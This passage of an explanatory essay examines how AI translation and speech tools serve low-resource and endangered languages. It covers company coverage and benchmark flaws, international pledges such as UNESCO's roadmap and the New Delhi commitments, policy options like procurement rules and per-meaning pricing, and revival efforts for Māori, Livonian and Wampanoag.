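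Bird's argument is strongest for languages with a few hundred speakers who all know another language. It is much weaker for Hausa or Yoruba, because tens of millions of their speakers could use a working voice assistant and many of them don't speak English well. Leaving those languages alone would protect them from extraction but leave their speakers without such tools. If developers begin by asking people what they want, they can end up building a radio archive for one community and a banking assistant for another.

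### What companies' broad coverage has achieved

In 2022 Meta released No Language Left Behind, a set of translation models for 200 languages. It reported automatic quality scores that were on average 44% higher than those of the previous best systems. This is a relative gain, so a system that went from 10 to 14.4 points would count as 44% better and still be close to useless. In 2023 Meta released speech recognition for more than 1,100 languages, and its error rate was less than half of Whisper's across 54 languages. For most of the 1,100 languages, Meta had relied on recordings of people reading the New Testament. Its newer Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages.

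Google announced in November 2022 that it would build a model for the 1,000 most spoken languages. In June 2024 it added 110 languages to Google Translate, bringing the total to 243. Most people can use this expansion because it came in an app they already had. Research models cover more languages than consumer products do. ChatGPT officially supports 59 languages (Castillo Parra and Dawson, *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?*), though it will attempt many more.

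Speakers who check this work often find it worse than the published scores suggest. Te Hiku's criticism of FLORES matters beyond Māori because Meta expanded that benchmark to 200 languages and used it to evaluate its own translation models. In 2025 Chihiro Taguchi and colleagues had people assess the expanded version in Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani. Many translations fell below the benchmark's 90% quality standard. Errors in the reference translations can lower a good system's score and raise the score of a bad system that makes the same errors.

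Still, broad coverage has helped people that community projects would not have reached for years. Meta's models are free to download, and local teams can correct and adapt them.

### International promises

The United Nations declared 2022 to 2032 the International Decade of Indigenous Languages. UNESCO, its agency for education and culture, leads the work under a Global Action Plan. Endorsing the plan does not legally oblige governments to fund schools or datasets.

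In 2025 UNESCO added a *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era*, whose stated aim is to guide efforts so that language technologies support all languages, including endangered ones. UNESCO surveyed people worldwide while preparing it. According to ENCATC's text of the same title, the roadmap divides responsibility among governments, researchers, communities and industry, but it can't compel any of them to act. The follow-up has mostly consisted of meetings and partnerships. One partnership, with the body that coordinates internet addresses, promotes web and email addresses in every script, which is useful but far from providing chatbots in languages such as Quechua.

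The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 are more specific because named companies signed them. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam. The companies promised to improve how they test AI across languages and cultures, and to publish anonymised statistics on AI use by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Companies are expected to report progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing international scheme, so those that do little mainly risk public embarrassment.

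Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the language pledge but fear it will become a box-ticking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and let independent researchers run their own tests. They also want tests to match how the AI will be used. An English health exam translated into Hindi, for example, may lack the questions that Indian patients have about tuberculosis.

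In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, followed up with advice on testing for the most dangerous capabilities. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* recommends reporting results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of as one overall score. It also recommends checking AI judges separately in each language. Joint testing by Singapore and other governments had found that AI judges and human experts disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu. This is good advice, but members can ignore it. The usage pledge could matter more for the study of language shift if companies break down the statistics by language.

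The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI) has tried to define what a language needs online. Its *Language Infrastructure Framework* sets the standard that a person should be able to complete everyday digital tasks in one language without having to switch to another. The framework's layers run from fonts and keyboards, through menus and messaging, to search engines and AI. A language falls short if, for example, someone can read the news in Amharic but has to type a password, confirm a payment or understand a fraud warning in English. CODI calls the framework a diagnostic tool and declines to rank languages. That makes it easier for communities to use, but it also means companies don't face the embarrassment of a low score. A related CODI report from July 2026 helps communities work out what data they need, and the toolkit for putting it into practice is still to come, according to CODI's *A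 New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*.

### Scores, contracts, prices and schools

| Measure | Who has to act | What it could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores for each language | Developers | Buyers and users learn where a system fails | Bad tests give false confidence |
| Procurement rules | Governments | Suppliers lose contracts if a system fails in a required language | Covers only public services |
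| Pricing by meaning | Developers | Removes most of the token premium | Doesn't improve the answers |
| Funding for schools and media | Governments | More speakers, more uses and more text | Slow and expensive |

Publishing scores is the cheapest of these measures. Anthropic already publishes exam results for 14 languages besides English. Other developers could do the same, and all developers could add tests of writing and speech. But scores alone change little, because a Quechua speaker who learns that every chatbot is bad at Quechua still has no good one to use.

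Governments can use procurement rules to act on the scores. A health ministry could name the languages its patients speak, have native speakers test each system on real leaflets and appointments, and refuse to pay for any language in which the system fails. It could also require the supplier to connect patients to an interpreter when the system can't handle a request. Some governments already have similar rules. Wales applies its language standards to chatbots, and in 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical text in federally funded healthcare. Procurement rules are probably the most useful measure for people who can't switch languages, because they apply where those people are most likely to be harmed.

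Pricing by meaning would charge the same for the same content in any language. A developer could divide the tokens in each language by that language's average premium and raise the basic price to cover the difference. The new price is

$$p' = p \sum_L f_L P_L$$

where $p$ is the old price per token, $f_L$ is the share of all content in language $L$ (measured by its length in English), and $P_L$ is its token premium. Suppose that 95% of content is in English and 5% is in languages with a premium of 3. The sum is 1.10, so English speakers pay 10% more and the others pay 63% less. If prices fall tenfold a year, the increase sets English speakers back by about two weeks.

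A company that stopped charging by the token might lose English-speaking customers to a rival that still did. Google used to charge by the character for some Gemini models, but that also favours some scripts, such as Amharic's, which need fewer characters. The best argument for the change is that developers would pay for their inefficient tokenizers and so have a reason to improve them.

Schools and media act on the causes of language shift more directly than any software does. Basque schools, for example, have produced many new speakers, though the use of Basque in the street has grown little. Broadcasters give a language an audience and, over time, an archive. Te Hiku could build its model because it had spent decades recording people for the radio. A writer in International Policy Digest argues that development banks should fund language data as a public good. The banks could get more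 from the same money by paying for local radio or schoolbooks and arranging with the speakers to keep the recordings and texts for later use.

### When parents have stopped passing on a language

The decision that matters most for Māori is whether parents speak it with their children, and technology has little influence on that. *The Potential Role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Early Te Reo Māori* (Moselen, 2024) reports that 34% of Māori adults are fluent, but only a small proportion speak the language fluently at home with their children. The 34% seems to include people who can hold a conversation (about 190,000, according to Duncan and colleagues), not only the 71,000 who are highly proficient. Moselen attributes the gap to painful experiences with the language, structural barriers and the low value that society has placed on it, none of which better speech recognition removes.

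Speech tools could help with smaller obstacles. A father embarrassed by his pronunciation can practise privately with Te Hiku's app, Rongo, before reading to his daughter. A teacher can search the archive for how an elder born in the 1920s told a story. But many of today's younger first-language speakers learned Māori in immersion preschools and schools before these tools existed.

Livonian, a language of the Latvian coast, is in a more extreme position. The last person who learned it as a first language died in 2013. In 2022 Valts Ernštreits, who heads the Livonian Institute and later helped edit UNESCO's roadmap, worked with colleagues on machine translation for the language's roughly 20 speakers. They wanted to open up Livonian folklore and life stories to more readers and make it easier to produce new texts. Both goals are achievable, but neither would give a child someone to talk to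 in Livonian.

People have brought a language back into the home from documents alone. In the 1990s Jessie Little Doe Baird began reconstructing Wampanoag, a Massachusetts language that nobody had spoken for more than a century, from sources that included a 17th-century Bible. She raised her daughter speaking it. AI could shorten the years of searching, comparing and compiling behind such work, provided that experts catch the forms it invents. But the revival also depended on Baird learning the language well and using it every day with her daughter from early childhood.
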